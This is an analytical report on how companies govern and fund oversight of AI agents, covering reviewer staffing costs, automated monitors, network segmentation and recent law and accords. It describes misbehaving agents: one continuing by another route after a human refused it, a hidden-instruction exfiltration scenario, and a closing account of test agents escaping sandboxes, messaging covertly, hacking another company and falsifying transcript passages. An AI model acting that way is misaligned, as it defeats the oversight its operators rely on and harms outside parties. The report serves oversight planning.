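Courts sometimes let shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee a company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company was Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and managers did not pass on repeated reports of contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court replied that this did not show that the directors had any system for monitoring food safety themselves. Food safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream,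 so the board had to make some effort to monitor it.

*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to executives. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The judge, Travis Laster, held that officers' duty is generally limited to their own area, that they must report serious warnings upwards, and that they breach the duty only if they act in bad faith. A few weeks later, he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. The case against Fairhurst ended too because the board could decide for itself whether to sue him.

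No Delaware court appears to have applied the duty to the oversight of an AI agent. The nearest comparison is probably cyber security. Hackers inserted malicious code into software updates from SolarWinds, whose products thousands of organisations used. The directors had delegated cyber security to a committee that did not report to the full board on it for more than two years. A judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022, finding poor oversight but not bad faith. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law, and Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable when a company has merely taken a business risk that turned out badly.

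If judges treat agents in the same way, directors of the invoice company have little to fear over double payments, because these are an expensive mistake but not a crime. The risk seems greater for a developer whose main product is agents, especially after its agents have broken into someone else's computers. If that developer's board never discussed the matter, it would resemble Blue Bell's. The board could protect itself with a committee, a regular report and a record of its response to warnings, which would cost far less than a team of reviewers.

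The threat of a lawsuit can influence boards. Boeing's directors settled a claim over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021, after a judge refused to dismiss it. Insurers paid, so the directors did not lose their own money, but few boards would want to go through a similar case.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight, and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. They must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and share these reports and the company's responses with directors and officers at least once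 a quarter. This reporting addresses one of the problems at BP, where a report to the chief executive left out three deaths at Texas City.

The law sets no budget or staffing level, but it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. A company that promised in its framework to keep 50 people on oversight would break the law if it cut the team to 20. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company not to publish the number. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

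Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits are useful because they force a company to spend money on being checked, but they lead to more reviewers or better shutdown equipment only if the auditor has a standard for how much oversight is enough.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its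 own assessment. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The last commitment matters most for leaders because it gives a specific group of directors a continuing task. A committee that receives an auditor's report about a broken shutdown procedure cannot easily claim later that it did not know, and that knowledge might help shareholders prove bad faith under Delaware law. The accord is less clear about resources. Companies promise to "empower" the internal team, which suggests authority and perhaps staff, but they do not commit to any amount of either.

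The accord is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. The commitments have no deadlines, so a signatory that has done nothing has not yet broken them. One that already had a suitable board committee, as OpenAI arguably did, may have had to change very little.

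Some indirect enforcement is possible. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break their public promises. This is plausible for a clear promise, such as appointing an outside auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "empower" a team.

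The heads of several companies attended the meeting without signing the accord, including those of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has signed the EU code, whereas Meta has signed the accord but not the code. The code is more demanding on resources than the accord, though companies may have had other reasons for refusing the code.

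### Named executives in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, people in the most senior jobs need a regulator's approval and a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the regulators can fine or ban that person for not taking the steps someone in the job could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The regulators have to prove that the person's steps were inadequate.

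The regime has already been used to fine an executive responsible for technology. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed so badly that many could not use their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised the new system's supplier, including by checking whether the supplier was ready.

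A bank that rents a model for its payments agent is in a similar position. The executive responsible would want evidence that the shutdown works and that reviewers can keep up, because relying on the supplier's assurances is a weak defence. This gives someone powerful inside the company a personal reason to ask for oversight funding. A US stock-trading rule similarly requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls every year. However, the British regime does not specify how many reviewers are reasonable, and executives can also protect themselves by producing a lot of paperwork. The invoice company is not a financial firm, so none of its executives face this kind of liability.

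### Do these rules compel funding?

A rule can force a company to spend money by setting a minimum number of staff. California, for example, requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two intensive care patients, so a hospital with ten such patients must pay for at least five nurses. Among the rules on AI and company oversight described here, only the EU's requirement that two people check biometric matches is similar. Most of the others require a role, a document or a process, which a company can often provide without giving anyone much time for oversight.

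Even a vague rule can lead a company to fund oversight if breaking it risks a fine. In the earlier example, a reviewer who cost $150,000 a year saved the company only an expected $120,000. Suppose a law like Article 26 covered the invoice agent, and the company had a 0.5% chance each year of a $10 million fine if it had no reviewer. The expected fine would be 0.005 × $10 million, or $50,000 a year. Hiring the reviewer would then save the company an expected $170,000 a year, more than the reviewer's $150,000 cost.

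This calculation depends on the regulator treating the missing reviewer as a breach. If the company can avoid the fine by naming an existing clerk in a policy, it will save the $150,000 and still comply. Regulators and judges may decide what "necessary support" or "reasonable steps" mean for agents, which would give companies a clearer requirement to budget for. That will probably take years, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

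Fixed amounts would not suit every agent, since one that resets passwords needs fewer reviewers than one that rejects job applicants. Improvements in software could also make any ratio outdated within a year or two. The National Law Review likewise argues that technical safeguards could become obsolete if regulators prescribed each one. The Cato Institute considers the accord's flexibility, including the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, an advantage over government licensing.

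These objections are strongest against a single limit for every company. A regulator could instead require each company to set its own limit on how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour, explain the choice and keep records of whether staff stayed within it. The company with 9.6 seconds per applicant would then have to defend that figure in writing. It might choose a bad limit, but an auditor or a board committee would at least have its explanation and records to check.

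For now, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code contain the clearest requirements on resources, but both are voluntary. The binding rules mostly give people inside a company a better argument for funding, for example when a chief risk officer asks for more staff, but they do not guarantee that the company will provide it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires of leaders or the company | Resources | Who enforces it, and from when |
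|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems so that people can oversee and stop them | No budget; two people must confirm biometric matches | National authorities or the AI Office, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people with authority; suspend risky systems | "Necessary support", with no amount | National authorities or the AI Office, from the same dates |
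| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Developers of the most advanced models that sign | Assign responsibility at every level; promote a healthy risk culture | Staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate" to the risk | Voluntary; the AI Office enforces the underlying duties from 2 August 2026, or 2027 for older models |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions; staff can deactivate systems | Organisations take needs into account | Nobody; available since January 2023 |
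| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Top management leads and regularly reviews the system | The organisation must provide what the system needs | Private certification bodies; available since December 2023 |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | Try in good faith to set up and monitor reporting; respond to warnings | None specified | Courts, usually after shareholders sue; directors since 1996, officers expressly since 2023 |
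| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; share employees' reports with directors | None specified | State attorney general, from 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers within its scope | Annual audits | No staffing level for oversight identified | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six signatories, morally but not legally | Internal controls and team, external auditor, independent board committee | An "empowered" team, with no amount | No supervising agency; signed 29 September 2026 |
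| UK Senior Managers Regime | Senior managers of most financial firms | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Whatever is reasonable, with no amount | Financial regulators, from 2016 for banks and later for other firms |

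## Funding human checkpoints

Most of the binding rules leave the number of reviewers to the company, so its leaders have to work out how many of an agent's actions a person should review, how long a careful review takes and how much harm it prevents. They can work out the first two from the company's own records. The harm prevented is harder to estimate, and recent experiments suggest that people who oversee agents miss a lot.

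### Before, during or after the action

A hypothetical large retailer uses agents to issue refunds, order stock and pay suppliers. Together, the agents take 40,000 actions a day. Each person who oversees them costs the company $120,000 a year and has six productive hours a day. All these figures are invented.

The retailer can require *approval before an action*. The agent waits, so a reviewer who spots a problem can prevent the harm. The staff cost grows with the number of requests. The company also needs software that holds the action so that the agent cannot release it, a screen that shows the reviewer the relevant evidence, and training in recognizing bad requests. The main disadvantage is delay, since even a customer who is owed a refund has to wait for the reviewer.

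An agent may continue after a person refuses its request. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, refused several requests, but the agent found another way to proceed. The retailer's software should therefore block the payment itself, whichever tool the agent uses.

*Live monitoring* means that a person watches the agent at work and may interrupt it without asking anyone. The staff cost depends on the hours covered. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, and each person supplies 30, so the retailer would have to hire six people for $720,000 a year. Work is delayed only when someone interrupts it. But 40,000 actions a day is about 28 a minute, far more than anyone can read. The consultancy Bain makes the same point about thousands of actions a day, and adds that a kill switch is useless without signals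 that show when to use it. Much of the money for live monitoring should therefore go on alarms and on practice in responding to them.

*Review afterwards* is the cheapest of these checkpoints and causes no delay. If the retailer checks 100 random actions a day at six minutes each, the work takes ten hours a day, or two people at $240,000 a year. This works well for common errors. If an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong, reviewers will probably notice on the first day. But a single harmful action has only a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. Sampling from the 800 riskiest actions raises the chance to 1 in 8, but the money may be gone before anyone reviews the action. Baum and colleagues object that reviewing patterns is too coarse when small actions add up to a harm that nobody can recognise until it has happened.

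| Checkpoint | Staff | Tools | Training | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Grows with the number of requests | Software that holds the action; a screen with the evidence | Judging requests and refusing them | Every held action waits |
| Live monitoring | Grows with the hours covered | Alarms; a pause control outside the agent | Recognising trouble and practising interruptions | None until someone interrupts |
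| Review afterwards | Grows with the size of the sample | Complete logs that the agent cannot edit; ways to reverse actions | Reconstructing what an agent did | None, but the harm may be done |

### How many reviewers

For approval before an action, a simple formula gives the size of the team:

reviewers = actions per day × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

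Suppose the retailer's rules require approval for 2% of actions and a proper review takes six minutes. The 40,000 daily actions then produce 800 requests, which take 80 hours to review. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the retailer needs 14 reviewers, who cost $1.68 million a year.

If the company's leaders fund five reviewers, the team has 30 hours a day for the same 800 requests, or 2.25 minutes per request. The company saves $1.08 million, and its policy still requires a person to approve every risky action.

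Fourteen is also a minimum, because the formula assumes an average day and makes no allowance for holidays. On a day with 900 requests, 14 reviewers would finish 840 and leave 60 for the next morning. If each reviewer is away for 25 of the year's 250 working days, the retailer needs 15. If the agents run overnight, requests will queue up unless some reviewers work nights.

Delaying requests for human review adds costs beyond the reviewers' salaries. If each held request costs the retailer $2 in lost discounts and annoyed customers, 200,000 requests a year add $400,000. If leaders approve the salaries without budgeting for these delays, other departments may ask for exemptions from review within a month.

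### When the full team pays for itself

If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster, the retailer's 200,000 requests a year include 20 harmful ones. If the full team, with six minutes, catches 60% of them and the small team, with 2.25 minutes, catches 20%, the full team lets 8 through and the small team lets 16 through.

The full team costs $1.68 million in salaries and prevents 12 harmful actions, so it breaks even if each action would have caused an average loss of $140,000. If a typical loss is $20,000, the retailer would do better financially to hire nobody and accept the losses. If it is $500,000, the team prevents $6 million in losses at a cost of $1.68 million.

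On these assumptions, the team of five is the worst value, because its $600,000 prevents four losses, or $150,000 per loss prevented. The retailer should fund 14 reviewers if a typical loss exceeds $140,000 and none if it is lower. Five is never the best choice. This result depends on the catch rates. If the hurried reviewers caught 30%, they would stop six harmful actions at $100,000 each, and five reviewers would be the best choice for losses between $100,000 and $180,000. A company therefore needs to measure what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch before it can tell whether it has hired too few or too many.

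The retailer breaks even at $140,000 on salaries alone. Adding the $400,000 for waiting raises that to about $173,000. If outsiders bear 40% of each loss, as in the earlier example of the invoice company, the retailer's break-even point on salaries alone rises to about $233,000.

### Sending fewer actions for approval

The retailer could also require approval for only 1% of actions. It would then have 400 requests a day and need seven reviewers, at $840,000 a year. If everything it stopped checking was harmless, such as refunds of less than $10, the reviewers would still catch 12 of the 20 harmful actions, and the team would break even if each catch prevented a $70,000 loss. But if the retailer instead checked every other request, the reviewers would see only 10 of the harmful actions and catch six. The break-even point would still be $140,000 per catch, and 14 harmful actions would get through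 instead of eight.

The saving comes from sorting requests well, so the staff who know the work best should spend time on the sorting rules. Five reviewers could give each request the full six minutes if the rules sent them only 0.75% of actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for requests whose consequences would be hard to reverse, and those requests are a reasonable place to start.

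Writing rules in advance does not automatically reduce the work of supervising an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

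The rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. They also gave less protection. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved many of the excessive actions.

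A finance department that writes precise limits for its own payments should do better than members of the public with four broad categories. But the experiment suggests that managers should count how many of their rules settle a case. Any rule that refers a case to a person requires funding for that person's time.

### What happens when work outgrows the reviewers

A real software company had a shortage similar to the retailer's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally checks before it takes effect. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the AI tools, and it reached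 the target in the tenth month.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

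The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that the capacity for careful review was roughly fixed, and that extra requests got quick approvals or no human review. If the retailer's reviewers behave the same way, five of them will check some of the 800 requests properly and approve the rest with little scrutiny, instead of spending 2.25 minutes on each.

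It is less clear that quality suffered. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI and whose developers chose when to start using the tools. Engineers can usually undo a bad change to a program, whereas the retailer may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The result therefore gives some reassurance about reversible work, but very little about the requests that most need a checkpoint.

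The pattern may not be limited to one employer. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review alongside targets for output, decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and track the code that people no longer look at. An executive who orders twice as much output from agents would also have to say who will check it or which parts will go unchecked.

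### How often people approve what they should refuse

The retailer's 60% catch rate assumes that reviewers with enough time use it well. The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers the AI developer's own coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But when the agent presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They may have more opinions about plans, but it also seems likely that people think harder about one important decision than about each of many routine commands.

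Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment on 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, the firm replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check that it sells as part of the product. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people guarding their employer's money might be more careful. Even so, the figure is far below 60%. If the retailer's 14 reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, they would stop fewer than three a year, and the team would pay for itself only if each loss exceeded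 about $600,000.

People judge an AI agent's requests much better when they can see what each request would do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy full invoice records into a file and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know what is in the file.

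Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

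Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With so few participants, the advantage of linked evidence over the plain log could be due to chance. The study was also exploratory, and half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Each of the retailer's 14 reviewers would see a malicious request about once every eight months.

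Better screens could still save a lot of staff time. The volunteers took about half a minute because the evidence was in front of them, whereas the retailer's six minutes would include opening records and finding the original order. At 33 seconds per request, two people could handle all 800. The retailer should not plan on a team of two, because some requests will always need a phone call to a supplier. But it should probably pay for a better screen before it hires the fourteenth reviewer. It should also expect more refusals. If reviewers turned down 14% of legitimate requests, as the volunteers with the linked evidence did, more than 100 valid payments and refunds a day would need a second look.

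Companies that neither pay for good approval screens nor reduce the number of requests may end up with no checkpoint at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of users' interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work, so managers should not read a rising approval rate as growing trust in the agent.

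### Paying to keep reviewers alert

Fatigue within a session may be only part of the problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, pay less attention and gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

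The position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new data. It discusses the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it does not show how much skill reviewers lose or how quickly. Anthropic's test found a decline over a single session, which looks more like tiredness or habit than lost expertise. A long-term loss of skill is plausible, and a company could check for it by testing the same reviewers every few months.

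Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and training in the errors to expect. The EU will require trained overseers for high-risk systems. These measures take time away from reviewing. If they cut each reviewer's productive time from six hours a day to five, the retailer would need 16 reviewers instead of 14, at an extra $240,000 a year. A week of initial training for 14 people would cost another $33,600 in salaries.

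Planting errors is much cheaper. The company adds requests it knows are bad to the queue, ensures they cannot take effect, and records who catches them. If the retailer planted 16 a day, its existing 14 reviewers could fit in the 96 minutes of extra work. That would provide 4,000 tests a year, whereas the 20 genuinely harmful requests would be far too few to measure how often reviewers catch bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss a test a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests, so somebody has to keep making them realistic.

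They also want overseers to have no stake in the output they approve and no targets that reward speed. This costs nothing in salaries, but managers who want the queue cleared quickly will dislike it. A team of 14 whose bonus depends on requests per hour may catch no more problems than a team of five.

### Paying for automated monitors instead

An automated monitor can check all 40,000 actions without fatigue. In Anthropic's test, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the rate did not fall in longer sessions. In a harder test on real cases, described in the earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

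If the retailer's monitor performed that well, it would wrongly stop 160 actions a day. Checking them would take 16 hours of staff time, so the retailer would need three reviewers, at a total of $360,000 a year. The monitor would also stop about 17 of the 20 harmful actions. If the reviewers recognised 60% of those and released the others by mistake, the retailer would prevent about ten losses a year. Fourteen reviewers without a monitor would prevent 12, but their salaries would cost almost five times as much. The software would add to the cost of the monitored system, but it would have to be very expensive to cancel the savings.

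These error rates come from a coding agent, and a monitor might do worse on refunds. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. People can also catch more than an automated reviewer. In Yan's experiment, participants who judged every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%.

A common objection to relying on a monitor is that someone must still check it, and a human reviewer sees only what the monitor stops. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where the contents of a file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer would have received no warning about the other 13. Anthropic found that in the cases its own check missed, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. An agent and a monitor from the same developer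 may also share blind spots, and one update could affect both.

It would be better to pay people to test the automated monitor than to have them approve whatever it lets through. In Anthropic's test, the monitor allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Paid staff could instead plant harmful actions, examine a sample of what the monitor allowed, and hire outsiders to attack it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran artificial attacks against Anthropic's monitor, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

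If the retailer employed two testers in addition to the three people who handle blocked actions, it would again have a team of five costing $600,000. With the monitor, those five would prevent about ten losses a year, compared with four if they hurried through 800 requests without it. The testers need checking too, but an auditor can examine the work of two testers far more easily than 40,000 actions a day.

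An automated monitor is probably a better use of money than human review for most of what agents do. It is a weaker substitute where one mistake could be disastrous, since even a 7% miss rate is too high for a payment that could bankrupt the company. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, although it has a commercial reason to recommend its automated check. Bain likewise recommends that a person confirm the agent's plan before any high-stakes or irreversible action. There may be only a few such actions a day, so a reviewer could spend half an hour on each.

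### What companies budget

This research gives leaders little basis for comparing their spending with other companies'. Bain advises companies to align funding with their governance of agents but gives no budget or team size, and neither Anthropic nor He and colleagues say what a review team costs. An average for AI governance staff would be only a rough guide because it would combine people who write policies with people who check requests.

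He and colleagues report that the software company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At the April rate, the tool costs about as much for 12 developers as one of the retailer's reviewers. The figure excludes the time people spend on review, which is covered by the salaries of engineers hired to do other work. A board could ask management to estimate that time and report it alongside the bill for the tools, the number of requests per reviewer, and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught.

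## Funding segmentation

Reviewers and monitors will miss some harmful actions, so a company also needs segmentation to limit how far the damage spreads. Most of the work is ordinary computer security, but it involves multiple departments. In 2026, two AI developers with large budgets found that the boundaries around their own test agents had failed.

### Segmentation, sandboxes and least privilege

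*Least privilege* means giving each identity, whether a person or a program, only the rights it needs. The retailer's refund agent needs the right to refund an order but not to change a customer's address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. That bot has too many rights even if the company has divided its network well.

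A *sandbox* is a closed environment for running an agent, often a virtual computer with few or no connections to anything else. Companies use sandboxes to test agents and to run code they do not trust. If an agent in a sandbox deletes every file it can find, the company loses only the files in the sandbox.

Segmentation separates the systems around an agent, so that an attacker who takes over the agent can't easily reach the rest of the company. Suppose the refund agent and the stock agent each have only the rights they need, but they run on the same server, which also stores an administrator's password. An attacker who takes over the stock agent may find the password and use it to issue refunds. If the agents ran on separate servers with separate passwords, the attacker could reach only the stock records. A sandbox also needs segmentation, because it offers little protection if it connects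 to a service that the rest of the company uses.

### How an attack could spread from support to refunds

The six agencies describe an attack on a hypothetical organisation whose agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up account information. The attack has five steps, and most of them could each be stopped or limited by a different control.

| What happens | What could stop or limit it |
|---|---|
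| The organisation adds another company's scheduling tool and gives it broad access without a thorough review | Least privilege: the tool sees appointment times and nothing else |
| An attacker takes over the tool | Possibly nothing, if the flaw is in the supplier's software |
| The agent relies on old permission decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions | A fresh check of every request |
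| The attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds | Segmentation: those agents have their own credentials, and the network blocks the connection |
| The attacker reads private data and manipulates payments | Human approval of large refunds |

The boundary at the fourth step protects billing and refunds, but the attacker can still misuse the customer accounts that the support agent can open. Protecting those accounts depends on the earlier controls.

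Some information must cross the boundary, because customers ask the support agent for refunds. The retailer could let the support agent send the refund agent only an order number and a reason. The refund agent would then look up the order itself and apply its own limits. An attacker could still submit false requests, but could not raise the limit or send the money to a new account. The agencies similarly recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

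### Why leaders have to decide

The manager of the support agent can remove permissions that the scheduling tool does not need. Separating support from refunds is harder, because both may depend on systems that belong to other departments or have no clear owner. Suppose 30 of the retailer's programs read the customer database through one old administrator account. Someone has to find all 30, give each its own account and check that nothing breaks before closing the old one. The marketing and warehouse teams would have to change software that works, mainly to protect refunds. They are unlikely to prioritize this unless an executive above both teams insists.

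Segmentation also slows down new projects. An engineer might connect an agent to an open system in an afternoon, whereas a segmented system needs a new account, a new network rule and a test. It makes agents somewhat less convenient too. An agent with access to everything can deal with a late parcel, a wrong charge and a missed appointment in one conversation, but a segmented agent has to pass parts of the conversation on. The executive who bought the agents to save time will hear about these delays every week, but may never learn that segmentation stopped an attack from spreading.

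Leaders also have to choose which boundaries between agents to pay for, because some are not worth the effort. For example, separating an agent that answers questions about opening hours from one that tracks parcels may achieve little.

### What the retailer would pay for

Suppose the retailer runs 12 agents and pays $15,000 a month for an engineer. The figures below are invented, like the retailer's other figures.

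| Item | What the money buys | To build | Each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts and credentials | A login for each agent, with keys that expire when a job ends | $60,000 | – |
| Network rules | Blocks between support, billing, stock and supplier payments | $90,000 | – |
| Isolated test environment | A copy of the systems with made-up customers | $75,000 | $60,000 |
| Logs that agents cannot alter | Separate storage, and tools for searching it | $30,000 | $40,000 |
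| Upkeep | One engineer who reviews access, updates the rules and tests them | – | $180,000 |
| Total | | $255,000 | $280,000 |

The retailer would spend $1,095,000 over three years, less than a quarter of it on building the boundaries. A board that approves segmentation as a one-off project would therefore fund only this smaller part and not the upkeep. Without upkeep, nobody would remove the logins of agents the company no longer uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents actually running.

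Separate logs are worth funding because they help people find out what an agent did. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies also warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs, so the retailer should expect to pay for tools that pick out the important entries as well as for storage.

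Segmentation mainly reduces the size of a loss and may not change the chance that an attacker gets in somewhere. Suppose an attack would cost the retailer $8 million if it reached every system and $1 million if it were confined to customer support. Segmentation would then save $7 million per attack. At an average cost of $365,000 a year, it would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack were above about 5% a year.

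Delays raise that figure. If segmentation holds up ten new connections a year by three weeks each, and each week of delay costs $5,000, the annual cost rises to $515,000 and the break-even chance to about 7%. If customers and suppliers would bear 40% of the loss, the retailer's break-even chance is about 12%. Leaders who find this too expensive can start with the most valuable boundary. If separating support from refunds would prevent $5 million of the $7 million loss and cost $120,000 a year, its break-even chance would be 2.4%.

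### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access.

The fullest account is in the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI had separated the agents from each other and from the internet, but they needed to install software, so it let them reach an internal service that supplied it. Many of them used the same credential, and the service could reach the internet. Agents began using the service to leave messages for each other, and then exploited flaws in it to get online.

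OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new work. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

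Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

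Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They believe the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Boundaries between agents therefore matter as well as the boundary with the outside world. They also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a good reason to keep a second log beyond the agents' reach.

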